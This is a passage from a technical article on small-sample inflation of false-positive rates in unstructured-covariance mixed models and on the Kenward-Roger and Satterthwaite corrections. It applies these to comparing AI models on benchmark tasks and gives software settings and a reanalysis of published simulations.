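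With more conditions, a sample can understate the variance of many more contrasts. T² is the largest squared t statistic that any contrast of the m conditions can produce, so computing it amounts to searching every weighting of the models, such as 0.6 of model A plus 0.4 of model D minus model F, for the one that looks most significant. If there are only slightly more tasks than models, some weighting will barely vary from task to task in the sample, even though it varies a good deal in the population. Its estimated standard error is then tiny, so even a small average looks like a large effect.

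For normal data, the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix is too large on average by a factor of (n − 1)/(n − m − 1), provided n is greater than m + 1. With nine conditions (m = 9) and 20 units (n = 20), the factor is 19/10. When no difference exists, T² then averages 15.2, compared with 8 if the covariance matrix were known. The 5% cutoff of the chi-squared distribution with 8 degrees of freedom is 15.5, only slightly above that average. An analyst who used this cutoff would report a difference in 36% of studies where none exists.

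Survey statisticians have had the same problem. *Pairwise likelihood estimation and limited‐information goodness‐of‐fit test statistics*, which tests models of yes/no survey answers, cites a warning by Fay that an unstable inverse can produce so many false positives that a Wald test becomes unusable. In the paper's simulations, the Wald test performed poorly when the model was large and the sample was small.

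The effect fades as n grows. Penn State's worked example tests whether 737 women met the recommended intake of five nutrients. T² is 1,758.54, and dividing it by 5 gives 351.7. The exact scaling also multiplies this by 732/736, which lowers it only to 349.8.

Under the null hypothesis, the distribution of T² does not depend on the true covariance matrix, because rescaling the differences or replacing them with other combinations changes d̄ and S in ways that cancel. The error rate therefore depends only on n, m and the cutoff, not on how similar the models are or whether sphericity holds.

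### Haverkamp and Beauducel's simulations

Haverkamp and Beauducel (2017) used simulations in SPSS, a widely used statistics package, to show the size of the problem. They generated normally distributed data for 20, 40, 60, 80 or 100 people on 3, 6 or 9 occasions, with no true differences between the occasion means. They drew 5,000 samples for each combination of sample size and number of occasions, and analysed each sample with several methods, including a mixed model with an unstructured covariance.

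They repeated this for four populations. In two, every pair of occasions had the same correlation, either 0 or 0.5, so sphericity held. In the other two, the odd-numbered occasions correlated at 0.8 with one another and the even-numbered ones at 0 or 0.5, which violates sphericity.

With nine occasions and 20 people, the unstructured model gave false positives in 22.7%, 23.2%, 22.7% and 23.4% of samples in the four populations. The formula gives 23.4% for all of them. With 5,000 samples, each estimate has a standard error of 0.6 percentage points, so all four are consistent with the formula. Violating sphericity made no detectable difference to this model's false-positive rate, as the theory predicts.

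Haverkamp and Beauducel's questionnaire example confirms that SPSS used n − 1 degrees of freedom, since it reported an F statistic on 8 and 89 degrees of freedom for 90 men and nine items. For their full set of designs, the formula gives these error rates:

| People (n) | 3 occasions | 6 occasions | 9 occasions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 5.9% | 11.3% | 23.4% |
| 40 | 5.4% | 7.6% | 11.5% |
| 60 | 5.3% | 6.6% | 8.8% |
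| 80 | 5.2% | 6.2% | 7.7% |
| 100 | 5.2% | 5.9% | 7.1% |

The simulations followed this pattern. With three occasions, the unstructured model's error rate stayed close to 5% at every sample size. With six, it was well above 5% for 20 people and slightly above for 40. With nine, it was above Bradley's limit of 7.5% for up to 60 people. Haverkamp and Beauducel recommend at least 80 people for an unstructured model with six or more occasions. The formula suggests that keeping the rate near 7.5% takes about 40 people with six occasions and about 86 with nine, so 80 is more than enough for six but slightly too few for nine.

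The false positives come from the number of covariance parameters, not from mixed models in general. A mixed model with compound symmetry had the correct error rate on the same kind of data when sphericity held, but it gave too many false positives at every sample size when sphericity failed. For small samples with many occasions, Haverkamp and Beauducel recommend repeated measures ANOVA with the Huynh-Feldt correction.

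These results came from an F test, which was already an improvement on the normal cutoff. Haverkamp and Beauducel chose it because of earlier simulations in *Advancing the Science of Spatial Neglect Rehabilitation* (Goedert, Boston and Barrett, 2013). Haverkamp and Beauducel report that a mixed model with a normal cutoff gave many false positives in those simulations, while the F test with between-within degrees of freedom did not inflate the false positive rate. The two studies' results probably differ because of their covariance models. The mixed model that Goedert and colleagues describe gives each patient an intercept and a slope over time, which requires only four variance and covariance parameters, however many assessments there are.

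A small sample is much less of a problem for this test when there are few conditions, which helps to explain why the false positives can go unnoticed. Goedert and colleagues also reviewed 78 studies of treatments for neglect. The median study had 14.5 patients, fewer than in any of Haverkamp and Beauducel's designs, but the average number of assessments was only 2.8. With 14 patients and three assessments, the formula gives an error rate of 6.3%. Haverkamp and Beauducel also note that earlier simulations with four occasions had found the unstructured model satisfactory.

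The formula can also correct a published result. For the 90 men, SPSS gave F = 1.76 and p = 0.095. Multiplying F by 82/89 gives 1.62, and comparing this with the exact distribution, F(8, 82), gives p = 0.13. The uncorrected result from the unstructured model had seemed to provide slightly stronger evidence of a difference than repeated measures ANOVA, which gave p = 0.120, but the corrected result does not.

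### Trials with few groups

Public health researchers face the same problem when they assign whole schools or communities to a treatment. *Analysis of multiple-period group randomized trials* (Moyer, Heagerty and Murray, 2022) simulated trials with two arms, five time periods, 10, 20 or 40 groups per arm, and 40 members per group. It ran 1,000 simulations for each setting and checked whether the average outcome changed differently over time in the two arms, using a test with four numerator degrees of freedom.

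When these trials surveyed new people in each period and had few groups per arm, an unstructured covariance with between-within degrees of freedom gave too many false positives. The Kenward-Roger correction prevented this in simulated data where each group's average varied randomly from period to period around a stable level. Moyer and colleagues attribute the improvement to the correction's more conservative degrees of freedom.

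Hotelling's result for two arms shows roughly how much the false positive rate rises. The total number of groups minus 2 replaces n − 1, so 10 groups per arm provide 18 degrees of freedom. If an analyst compares the unadjusted F for the group averages with F(4, 18), the true false positive rate is 9.2%. It is 6.7% with 20 groups per arm and 5.8% with 40. The smallest of these trials measures 800 people in each period, but the covariance matrix of the group averages is estimated from only 20 groups.

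### Error rates for comparisons of AI models

The formula applies directly to an AI evaluation if the scores are roughly normal and the table is complete. The table below gives the true error rate of the omnibus test when the analyst uses n − 1 denominator degrees of freedom, followed by the rate with a chi-squared cutoff:

| Units (n) | 3 models | 5 models | 10 models |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 | 8.2% / 17.7% | 26.4% / 46.3% | Impossible |
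| 12 | 6.6% / 11.4% | 13.2% / 23.7% | 65.7% / 80.8% |
| 20 | 5.9% / 8.5% | 8.9% / 14.3% | 29.4% / 44.0% |
| 50 | 5.3% / 6.3% | 6.3% / 8.1% | 11.1% / 15.6% |
| 100 | 5.2% / 5.6% | 5.6% / 6.4% | 7.6% / 9.4% |

In a plausible evaluation of five equally good models on 12 long tasks, the false positive rate would be about 13%. With ten models on 20 tasks, it would be about 29%. T² cannot be used for ten models on seven units because it requires at least as many units as conditions. Meeting that minimum does not guarantee a usable test, since the n − 1 cutoff gives a false positive 53% of the time with five models on five tasks.

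To stay within Bradley's limit of 7.5% with the n − 1 cutoff, a comparison needs 9 units for three models, 29 for five and just over 100 for ten. Adding a model to a leaderboard therefore raises the omnibus test's false positive rate unless the number of tasks grows too. Running each task more often does not help, because it makes the scores more precise without adding tasks.

The choice of unit can determine whether the error rate is seriously inflated. For the six language models on 1,497 MMLU-Pro questions, the error rate would be 5.1% with questions as the units and 15.8% with the 14 subjects as the units. Six models on the 51 software projects in CASE-Bench would give about 7%. A claim about new projects based on five models and SWE-EVO's seven projects would have an error rate of 26.4%, as shown in the first row of the table.

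Comparing two models chosen before seeing the scores avoids the inflation. In a complete table, the unstructured covariance model estimates the standard error of model A minus model B from those two models' scores alone. The test is then the paired t test, which is exact for normal data with n − 1 degrees of freedom, however many other models are in the table. An analyst with ten models and 20 tasks can therefore run a true 5% test of whether a new model beats its predecessor. Choosing the two models with the largest gap and then testing them brings the inflation back, because the analyst has already searched the contrasts for a large one.

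The exact cutoff is also easy to use for the omnibus test on a complete table. The analyst can multiply the software's unadjusted F by (n − m + 1)/(n − 1) and compare the result with F(m − 1, n − m + 1). In SAS, an option for unstructured models prints closely related statistics, and SAS's *The MIXED Procedure* says they can perform much better in small samples than the default F. With five models and 12 tasks (m = 5, n = 12), the exact test raises the cutoff for the unadjusted F from 3.36 to 5.28.

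This exact result no longer holds once scores are missing. Some pairs of models then share fewer tasks than others, so no single n describes how precisely the data determine the covariance matrix. Incomplete tables therefore need an approximate correction. Haverkamp and Beauducel advised against unstructured models in small samples only when no such correction was available, and they tested the Kenward-Roger correction in their 2019 follow-up.

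## How the Kenward-Roger correction works

The Kenward-Roger correction is an approximation that works for a wide range of mixed models, including those for tables with missing scores. *Small sample inference for fixed effects from restricted maximum likelihood* (Kenward and Roger, 1997) introduced it for models fitted by REML. The correction first replaces the estimated covariance matrix of the fixed effects with one that allows for the uncertainty in V̂, which usually makes the standard errors larger. It then multiplies the F statistic by a factor λ and compares the result with an F distribution whose denominator degrees of freedom also depend on that uncertainty.

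### Why the usual standard errors are too small

Let Φ = (X′V⁻¹X)⁻¹ be the covariance matrix of the fixed-effect estimates when V is known, and let Φ̂ be the version that the software calculates from V̂. Φ̂ understates the true variance for two reasons.

One is that the fixed effects themselves depend on V̂ when scores are missing. If model C skipped some tasks, the mixed model uses the scores of A and B on those tasks to adjust its estimate of C's mean, and V̂ determines the size of the adjustment. A different sample would give a different V̂ and a different adjustment, which adds noise to β̂. Kackar and Harville showed in 1984 that this noise simply adds to the variance:

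Var(β̂) = Φ + Λ

Here Λ is the variance of the difference between β̂ and the estimate the analyst would get if V were known.

The other reason is that Φ̂ is too small on average even as an estimate of Φ. Generalised least squares uses the weights that minimise the variance calculated from V̂, so it gives extra weight to scores whose variance V̂ happens to underestimate, and the minimum it finds is too low. *F approximations with Split Plot applications* (Christensen, 2024) explains that Φ̂ tends to fall below Φ, which is itself no larger than the true variance of β̂.

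A small example shows both effects. Suppose models A and B attempt six short tasks and six long ones. The analyst assumes that A's expected lead is the same in both groups, but lets the variance of the differences differ between groups and estimates it separately from each group's six tasks. Suppose the true variance of the average lead is 12 in each group. If the analyst knew this, equal weights would be best and the combined lead would have a variance of 6. With estimated weights and normal data, the combined lead has a variance of 7, while the usual formula gives 5 on average. The two effects contribute equally to this gap. The Kenward-Roger adjustment raises the average estimate from 5 to 6.75.

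### The adjusted covariance matrix

The size of Λ depends on how uncertain the covariance parameters are and how strongly β̂ responds to them. Let θ₁, …, θᵣ be the parameters of V. In an unstructured model, these are the m(m + 1)/2 variances and covariances. The correction uses four quantities:

| Symbol | Definition | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
| Pᵢ | X′(∂V⁻¹/∂θᵢ)X | How the precision of the fixed effects changes with θᵢ |
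| Qᵢⱼ | X′(∂V⁻¹/∂θᵢ)V(∂V⁻¹/∂θⱼ)X | Used with P to find how errors in θᵢ and θⱼ affect β̂ |
| Rᵢⱼ | X′V⁻¹(∂²V/∂θᵢ∂θⱼ)V⁻¹X | Curvature, which is zero if V is linear in its parameters |
| wᵢⱼ | Covariance of θ̂ᵢ and θ̂ⱼ | How uncertain the parameter estimates are |

The wᵢⱼ form a matrix that Kenward and Roger call W, which has nothing to do with the Wald statistic W. A first-order Taylor expansion of β̂ around the true parameters gives

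Λ ≈ Φ [ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (Qᵢⱼ − PᵢΦPⱼ) ] Φ

The expression Φ(Qᵢⱼ − PᵢΦPⱼ)Φ is the covariance between the shift in β̂ per unit of error in θᵢ and the shift per unit of error in θⱼ. Multiplying by wᵢⱼ accounts for the typical size of those errors.

A second-order expansion of Φ̂ shows that its average falls short of Φ by about the same Λ, apart from a term involving R. The total shortfall is therefore about 2Λ, and the adjusted matrix is

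Φ̂_A = Φ̂ + 2Φ̂ [ Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ (Qᵢⱼ − PᵢΦ̂Pⱼ − ¼Rᵢⱼ) ] Φ̂

with estimates in place of all the unknown quantities. An unstructured matrix is a weighted sum of known matrices, with the variances and covariances as the weights, so R is zero if the software uses these as its parameters.

In a complete score table, β̂ is the vector of column averages whatever V is, so errors in V̂ do not affect it. Alnosaier and Birkes (2018) prove in *Inner workings of the Kenward–Roger test* that Qᵢⱼ then equals PᵢΦPⱼ, so Λ is zero and Φ̂_A equals Φ̂. The usual standard errors therefore need no adjustment. The omnibus test is inflated because it inverts the estimated matrix, and only the second part of the correction addresses this.

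The adjustment assumes that a small error in V̂ is as likely to shift β̂ up as down, which holds if any missing scores are a purely random subset. Tang (2025), in *Variance for Estimation and Prediction in Linear Mixed Effects Models Under MAR*, shows that this can fail under the weaker "missing at random" assumption. The correction then omits part of the variance, and that part does not shrink relative to the rest as the sample grows, so the standard errors can be too small even in a large study.

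### From the adjusted matrix to a p-value

Suppose the analyst tests q contrasts at once, stacked as the rows of L. For the omnibus test, q is m − 1. The statistic is the Wald statistic divided by q, with the adjusted covariance matrix in place of the usual one:

F = (1/q) (Lβ̂)′ (LΦ̂_A L′)⁻¹ (Lβ̂)

Kenward and Roger assume that, when there is no difference, λF approximately follows an F distribution with q and ν degrees of freedom. They find λ and ν by matching the mean and variance of λF to those of the F distribution.

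The mean and variance of F depend on how uncertain the estimated covariance matrix of the contrasts is. Two numbers summarise this:

Θ = L′(LΦ̂L′)⁻¹L

A₁ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ tr(ΘΦ̂PᵢΦ̂) tr(ΘΦ̂PⱼΦ̂)

A₂ = Σᵢ Σⱼ wᵢⱼ tr(ΘΦ̂PᵢΦ̂ΘΦ̂PⱼΦ̂)

where tr is the trace, the sum of a matrix's diagonal entries. A₁ reflects errors that make the contrasts' variances too high or too low overall. A₂ also counts errors that cancel in the total, such as one variance being too high and another too low. With a single contrast there is nothing to cancel, so A₁ and A₂ are equal.

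Taylor expansions give simple approximations for the mean and variance of F:

mean ≈ 1 + A₂/q

variance ≈ (2/q)(1 + B), where B = (A₁ + 6A₂)/(2q)

If V were known, A₁ and A₂ would be zero, and F would have the mean and variance of a chi-squared variable divided by q. These approximations do not reproduce the known exact tests, however, so Kenward and Roger replaced them with

E* = 1 / (1 − A₂/q)

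V* = (2/q) × (1 + c₁B) / [ (1 − c₂B)² (1 − c₃B) ]

The constants come from

g = [ (q + 1)A₁ − (q + 4)A₂ ] / [ (q + 2)A₂ ]

c₁ = g/h, c₂ = (q − g)/h, c₃ = (q + 2 − g)/h, where h = 3q + 2(1 − g)

The new formulas are close to the old ones when A₁ and A₂ are small. Kenward and Roger chose the constants to make the test exact in two special cases, not on the basis of any deeper theory, and Alnosaier and Birkes derived two other sets of formulas that also make it exact in those cases. In simulations of 40 models for incomplete designs, the error rates of the three versions never differed by more than 0.2 percentage points.

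Multiplying F by λ changes its mean and standard deviation by the same factor, so the ratio of the variance to the squared mean depends only on ν. The last step is therefore to find ν from this ratio, and then λ from the mean:

ρ = V* / (2E*²)

ν = 4 + (q + 2) / (qρ − 1)

λ = ν / [ E*(ν − 2) ]

The p-value is the probability that a draw from F(q, ν) exceeds λF. The degrees of freedom ν need not be a whole number.

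### The two exact cases

One of the two cases is balanced analysis of variance. In the textbook version, each group has the same number of independent scores and all scores share one variance. Only the overall scale is then uncertain, so A₁ = qA₂. The formulas simplify to λ = 1 and ν = 2q/A₂, which are the values for the standard F test.

The same simplification applies to a complete score table with one random intercept per unit. The intercepts cancel in any difference between conditions, so only the noise variance matters. A₂ is 2q/[(n − 1)(m − 1)], and ν is (n − 1)(m − 1). The result is the ordinary repeated measures ANOVA test, which the correction leaves unchanged. Christensen warns that such results do not hold if REML estimates a variance as zero.

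The other case is Hotelling's T², which applies to a complete table with an unstructured covariance. For the omnibus test,

A₁ = 2(m − 1)/(n − 1)

A₂ = m(m − 1)/(n − 1)

Putting these into the formulas gives

λ = (n − m + 1)/(n − 1), ν = n − m + 1

These are exactly the scaling and degrees of freedom of Hotelling's test, so the corrected omnibus test has a true error rate of 5% for normal data. E* equals (n − 1)/(n − m − 1), which is also the factor by which the inverse of the estimated covariance matrix is too large on average.

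Take the 15 people and 12 occasions from Haverkamp and Beauducel's 2019 simulations. There are 11 contrasts, so

A₁ = 22/14 = 1.57

A₂ = 132/14 = 9.43

E* = 1 / (1 − 9.43/11) = 7

When no difference exists, the unadjusted F statistic therefore averages 7 instead of roughly 1. The factor 1 − c₃B is zero, which makes V* infinite. In the limit, the fraction in the formula for ν goes to zero, leaving ν = 4. The scale factor is then λ = 4/(7 × 2) = 4/14. Hotelling's formula gives the same two values directly, since n − m + 1 is 4 and n − 1 is 14.

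The 5% cutoff of F(11, 4) is 5.94. Dividing by 4/14 gives a cutoff of 20.8 for the unadjusted F statistic. With n − 1 = 14 denominator degrees of freedom, the cutoff would be 2.57. The test's false positive rate stays at 5%, but in a sample this small it can detect only a very large difference.

### How Satterthwaite's method differs

Satterthwaite's method is the main alternative in mixed-model software. It changes only the degrees of freedom, leaving the standard errors and the F statistic as they are. For one contrast, it uses

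ν = 2 × (estimated variance of the contrast)² / (variance of that estimate)

When the variance estimate is more uncertain, ν is smaller and the cutoff is higher. Suppose a researcher trains three models with each of two methods, using unrelated seeds, and estimates a separate variance for each method. If the two estimates are equal, ν is 4. If one is much larger than the other, ν is close to 2, because nearly all the uncertainty comes from the three models trained with the more variable method.

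For a single contrast, the Kenward-Roger formulas give λ = 1 and the same ν as Satterthwaite's method, so the two methods can differ only in the standard error. In the example of six short and six long tasks, both would use 10 degrees of freedom if the two estimated variances were equal, but only Kenward-Roger would increase the standard error. In a complete table with an unstructured covariance, the standard errors are also the same, and both methods give the ordinary paired t test for model A minus model B.

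The omnibus test, however, involves several contrasts. As SAS describes it, Satterthwaite's method converts them into uncorrelated contrasts, finds the degrees of freedom of each, and combines these into a single ν. In a complete table with an unstructured covariance, every contrast has n − 1 degrees of freedom, so ν is also n − 1. Satterthwaite's method therefore gives the same test that produced inflated false-positive rates in Haverkamp and Beauducel's 2017 simulations.

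For 12 conditions and 15 units, the available omnibus tests compare as follows with normal data:

| Method | F multiplied by | Denominator degrees of freedom | Cutoff for the unadjusted F | True error rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chi-squared | 1 | Infinite | 1.79 | 83% |
| Satterthwaite | 1 | 14 | 2.57 | 69% |
| Kenward-Roger with the simple Taylor formulas | 0.54 | 235 | 3.4 | 57% |
| Kenward-Roger | 0.29 | 4 | 20.8 | 5% |

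The third row uses the mean and variance that Kenward and Roger started with, before they replaced them with E* and V*. The replacement accounts for most of the correction here. It also helps where no exact test exists. In one of Alnosaier and Birkes's incomplete designs, with nine treatments and 21 scores, it reduced the error rate from 20.5% to 6.7%.

### The 2009 revision

Some covariance structures are not linear in their parameters. Under a first-order autoregressive structure, for example, the correlation between two visits k steps apart is a single parameter raised to the power k. Kenward and Roger (2009) report in *An improved approximation to the precision of fixed effects from restricted maximum likelihood* that their original method works well for linear structures but less well for some nonlinear ones.

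The problem is in the 1997 formula's R term, which allows for the curvature of V but treats the covariance parameter estimates as unbiased. These estimates are generally biased when the covariance structure is nonlinear, so the 2009 version also estimates this bias and corrects for it.

The simplest example is a paired comparison, where the only relevant parameter is the spread of the differences. The REML estimate of their variance is unbiased, so the squared standard error needs no correction, and the 1997 formula makes none if the software uses the variance as its parameter. The square root of the estimate, however, is slightly too small on average. If the software uses the standard deviation instead, the formula wrongly reduces the squared standard error by a fraction 1/[2(n − 1)], and if it uses the logarithm of the standard deviation, by 1/(n − 1).

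These reductions are negligible in a large study, but not with three training seeds. Using the standard deviation as the parameter would make the squared standard error 25% too small and raise the false positive rate from 5% to 6.5%. Using its logarithm would raise the rate to 9.3%. The 2009 version of the correction accounts for the bias that causes these reductions. SAS warns that the second-order term can shrink standard errors, and that the result depends on the choice of parameters.

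The R term is zero for an unstructured covariance if the parameters are its variances and covariances. The R package mmrm instead uses the elements of a Cholesky factor, a kind of matrix square root, so its R term is not zero. CRAN's *Kenward-Roger*, the package's guide to these calculations, says that the difference can be small and will not affect the conclusions. That is reasonable for a typical clinical trial, but the paired example shows that it may not hold for a handful of units. The package's "linear" version, which drops the R term and matches SAS for unstructured models, is the better choice in a small comparison.

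### What can break the calculation

The software has to estimate the whole m × m covariance matrix, which requires more units than conditions. Hotelling's test needs only the differences between conditions, so an analyst with ten models and ten tasks can still calculate T² by hand. The mixed model has no REML solution in that case, because its likelihood increases without limit as the estimated matrix approaches one that cannot be inverted.

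The formulas can divide by zero even when there are enough units to fit the model. If n is m + 1, ν is 2 and the formula for λ becomes zero divided by zero, although the correct value is 2/(n − 1). If n is m + 3, as in the example of 15 people and 12 occasions, V* is infinite. Software needs special rules for such cases, and a rule that works for one design can be wrong for another.

The source code of the R package pbkrtest, *F-test and degrees of freedom based on Kenward-Roger approximation*, has two such rules. It sets λ to 1 if ν is within 0.01 of 2. It also prints the result for the unscaled F statistic by default if λ is 0.2 or less, and the summary notes that this statistic may be more reliable. That is sensible when λ is small because of a numerical failure. But in a complete table with an unstructured covariance, a small λ is correct. With five models and six tasks, replacing the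 correct λ of 0.4 with 1 would raise the error rate from 5% to 11.8%. With 15 models and 17 tasks, λ should be 3/16, and using the unscaled statistic would give an error rate of 38%.

Incomplete designs can fail less predictably. Alnosaier and Birkes simulated models with a random intercept for each block of scores, which have only two covariance parameters. In the worst case, the REML algorithm failed to converge for 11% of the datasets. In another design, one dataset gave λ = −79,700 because A₂ was far larger than q, which made E* a tiny negative number. A negative λ is meaningless because an F distribution has only positive values.

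They therefore counted a dataset as usable only if the algorithm converged, E* was positive and ν was above 4. For a design with ten scores, five treatments and three blocks, none of the 50,000 simulated datasets met all three conditions. The requirement on ν is stricter than necessary for a complete table, where Hotelling's test remains exact with fewer degrees of freedom. For an incomplete table, a ν of 4 or less is a reason to distrust the p-value.

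Variance estimates of zero cause a subtler problem. If the units barely differ, REML may estimate the variance of the random intercepts as zero, which removes the intercepts from the model. SAS then leaves that parameter out of the adjustment to the degrees of freedom and writes a message to its log. The analyst still gets a p-value, but it is calculated as if the variance were known to be zero. Checking the estimated variances and the log is therefore as important as checking that the algorithm converged.

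### Which software offers it

SAS, SPSS and mmrm can all combine the correction with an unstructured covariance, but the analyst has to request both. For a table with columns named score, model and task, the settings are:

| Software | Unstructured covariance | Correction |
|---|---|---|
| SAS PROC MIXED | `repeated model / subject=task type=un;` | `ddfm=kenwardroger` in the MODEL statement |
| SPSS MIXED | `/REPEATED=model \| SUBJECT(task) COVTYPE(UN)` | `/CRITERIA=DFMETHOD(KENWARDROGER)` |
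| R package mmrm | `us(model \| task)` in the formula | `method = "Kenward-Roger"`, with `vcov = "Kenward-Roger-Linear"` for the linear version |

SAS uses n − 1 degrees of freedom by default for unstructured models, although its documentation suggests that Kenward-Roger might be a better option. The SAS option `kenwardroger2` gives the 2009 version of the correction. SPSS uses Satterthwaite's method by default, according to IBM's reference page for the `MIXED` command, and has offered Kenward-Roger only since an update in April 2018, so Haverkamp and Beauducel could not use SPSS's version in their 2017 simulations. An analyst who keeps the SPSS default still gets an omnibus test with an inflated false-positive rate.

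The mmrm package is the most direct choice in R. It fits models without random effects and offers both Satterthwaite and Kenward-Roger adjustments, according to the manual from its publisher, openpharma. CRAN's *Package Introduction* lists REML as the default.

The pbkrtest package is less suitable for an unstructured covariance. According to the package manual, *Parametric Bootstrap, Kenward-Roger and Satterthwaite Based Methods for Test in Mixed Models* (Halekoh and Højsgaard, 2025), its Kenward-Roger test works on models fitted with `lmer` from the lme4 package. That function always adds independent noise with a single variance to each score. With one score per cell, it cannot separate this noise from a full covariance matrix of random effects, and by default it does not fit the model. If each AI model attempts each task several times, `lmer` can separate the two and fit the model. The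 lmerTest package offers the same correction for `lmer` models, and Christensen notes that both packages use the 1997 version. The choice of version makes no difference for the covariance structures that pbkrtest accepts, since they are all linear.

The manual also warns that the results may differ from those of other software. One possible reason is that programs can calculate the matrix W from either the observed or the expected curvature of the likelihood. SAS and mmrm use the observed curvature by default. The two curvatures are the same for a complete table with an unstructured covariance, but they can differ when scores are missing.

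The word "unstructured" in a program's settings can also be misleading. A teaching example from Portland State University, based on a study of 160 schools, uses `COVTYPE(UN)` in the SPSS line for random effects, where it applies to each school's intercept and slope and adds only three parameters. The Stata option `covariance(unstructured)` does the same in an example with 24 subjects. Neither example fits the model with m(m + 1)/2 parameters, which requires an unstructured covariance for the repeated scores themselves.

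The degrees of freedom in the output show whether the correction is working. For an omnibus test on a complete table of m models and n tasks, the denominator degrees of freedom should be n − m + 1. With five models and 12 tasks, the output should show 4 and 8 degrees of freedom. If it shows 4 and 11, the software has used n − 1, and the omnibus test's false positive rate is still inflated.

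## When the correction restores the error rate and when it does not

For a complete table in which every condition has its own mean, the corrected omnibus test is the same as Hotelling's exact test, so its error rate should be 5% with normal data. In simulations, Oberfeld and Franke found that the correction worked almost perfectly, but Haverkamp and Beauducel, in their 2019 follow-up, found false positive rates as high as 37% after correction.

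### Two studies that appear to disagree

Oberfeld and Franke simulated samples of 3 to 100 people measured under 4, 8 or 16 conditions, and analysed 5,000 tables for each combination in SAS. With normal data, the corrected unstructured model had the same error rates as Hotelling's test whenever there were at least two more people than conditions. It gave too many false positives when there was only one more person than conditions.

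The failure at m + 1 is probably numerical, because the formula for λ becomes zero divided by zero there and the software has to substitute a value. Oberfeld and Franke describe an earlier study that fits this pattern. In 2007, Muller and colleagues simulated nine conditions and found that, when sphericity failed, the corrected model gave too many false positives with 10 people but not with 20.

With even fewer units, such as four people measured in four conditions, REML has no solution, yet SAS reported convergence for up to 9% of the tables in some of Oberfeld and Franke's settings. An analyst should therefore count the units rather than rely on the convergence message.

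Haverkamp and Beauducel also used SAS, normal data and 5,000 samples per setting. For 12 occasions and a population that satisfied sphericity, they reported these error rates for the unstructured model:

| Analysis | 15 people | 30 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| SPSS, uncorrected | 69.4% | 24.7% | 8.8% |
| SAS, uncorrected | 56.3% | 19.6% | 7.8% |
| SAS, Kenward-Roger | 36.9% | 9.9% | 5.7% |

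Fifteen people is more than m + 1, so by Oberfeld and Franke's results the rates in the last row should all have been about 5%. The first two rows are also puzzling, because SPSS and SAS analysed identical samples with what was supposed to be the same model. Haverkamp and Beauducel compared the published algorithms and found no difference. They then tried Satterthwaite's degrees of freedom in SAS, because SPSS uses them by default, and got exactly the same three rates as before. They did not explain why the two programs' results differed, but recommended SAS over SPSS for unstructured models.

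The formula for the uncorrected omnibus test gives false-positive rates of 69.2% for 15 people, about 25% for 30 and about 9% for 100. These figures match the SPSS results, so the SAS results are the ones that need explaining.

### A trend test would explain the SAS results

An analyst can model measurement occasions as categories or as numbers. If the 12 occasions are categories, each has its own mean, and the omnibus test of whether the means are equal has 11 numerator degrees of freedom. If they are numbers, the model assumes the means lie on a straight line, and the test of whether the slope is zero has one numerator degree of freedom. When the true means are all equal, both null hypotheses are true, and each test should give a false positive 5% of the time.

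In SAS, a variable gets an omnibus test if it appears in the `CLASS` statement, which lists the categorical variables. Oberfeld and Franke's published code includes the condition variable there, so they ran an omnibus test. It is easy to leave the variable out, and analysts often do so intentionally. For example, a SAS program in UCLA's *Applied Longitudinal Data Analysis*, a set of worked textbook examples, fits a straight line over time with an unstructured covariance.

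The false positive rate of such a trend test can be calculated. Each person's m scores yield a slope u and m − 2 further contrasts z, which measure departures from a straight line. The model assumes that these further contrasts have population means of zero, so any departure of their sample averages from zero must be luck. Generalised least squares uses this to remove some of the luck from the average slope:

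estimated slope = ū − b̂′z̄

where b̂ holds the coefficients from a regression of u on z. If the analyst knew the coefficients, the adjustment could only make the slope more precise. With 12 occasions and 15 people, however, the software has to estimate ten coefficients from 15 observations.

The usual standard error is too small for two reasons. REML divides the residual sum of squares from the regression by n − 1, although only n − m + 1 degrees of freedom remain. The standard error also ignores the errors in b̂. For normal data, the squared test statistic that the software calculates is distributed as

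t² × (n − 1)/(n − m + 1) × 1/B

where t follows a t distribution with n − m + 1 degrees of freedom, and B is an independent draw from a beta distribution with parameters (n − m + 2)/2 and (m − 2)/2. B lies between 0 and 1 and allows for the errors in b̂. With 12 occasions and 15 people, the middle factor is 3.5 and B averages one third. The software compares the result with the cutoff for n − 1 degrees of freedom, as if neither factor existed.

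The predicted false positive rates are 56.4% for 15 people, 19.7% for 30 and 7.8% for 100. SAS gave 56.3%, 19.6% and 7.8%.

The same calculation shows why the correction would fall short. For a trend, the Kenward-Roger formulas multiply the estimated variance of the slope by 1 + 2(m − 2)/(n − 1) and leave the degrees of freedom at n − 1. The table compares this multiplier with the one that would make the variance estimate correct on average:

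| 12 occasions | 15 people | 30 people | 100 people |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiplier needed | 15.2 | 2.4 | 1.24 |
| Kenward-Roger multiplier | 2.4 | 1.7 | 1.20 |
| Predicted error rate after correction | 39% | 10% | 5.4% |
| Error rate in SAS | 36.9% | 9.9% | 5.7% |

The correction uses a Taylor expansion, which is accurate when the adjustment is small. It supplies nearly all of the increase needed with 100 people, but only a tenth with 15. The prediction for 15 people is two percentage points too high because the simple multiplier uses the expected curvature of the likelihood. With the observed curvature, the SAS default, the predicted rate is about 37%.

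Two other results fit the same explanation. Haverkamp and Beauducel found that, with nine occasions, the corrected error rate met Bradley's criterion at 30 people but not at 25. The calculation gives a corrected rate of just under 7.5% for 30 people and about 8.5% for 25.

The other result concerns compound symmetry in a population that violates sphericity. Haverkamp and Beauducel simulated one in which the odd-numbered occasions correlate at 0.8 with one another and all other pairs correlate at 0.5. With nine occasions, the compound symmetry model gave too few false positives in SAS but a rate close to 7.5% in SPSS. An omnibus test should give too many false positives in this population, as in the SPSS result, while a trend test should give too few, because the strongly correlated odd occasions include the first and last, which carry the most weight in a slope. With nine occasions, the true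 variance of the slope is 72% of the compound symmetry model's estimate, which implies an error rate of about 2%. With 12 occasions it is 85%, which implies a rate of about 3.4%. This matches the paper's conclusions, which list a rate below Bradley's lower limit of 2.5% only for nine occasions.

This explanation is inferred from how closely the numbers agree, and Haverkamp and Beauducel did not propose it. Checking the SAS code behind the simulations would confirm or refute it. If it is right, SAS and SPSS ran different tests, and neither program is more accurate. The corrected rate of 36.9% would then not apply to the omnibus test, for which Oberfeld and Franke's results hold.

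Readers can tell which test the software ran from the numerator degrees of freedom in the output. With 12 occasions, an omnibus test has 11 and a trend test has one.

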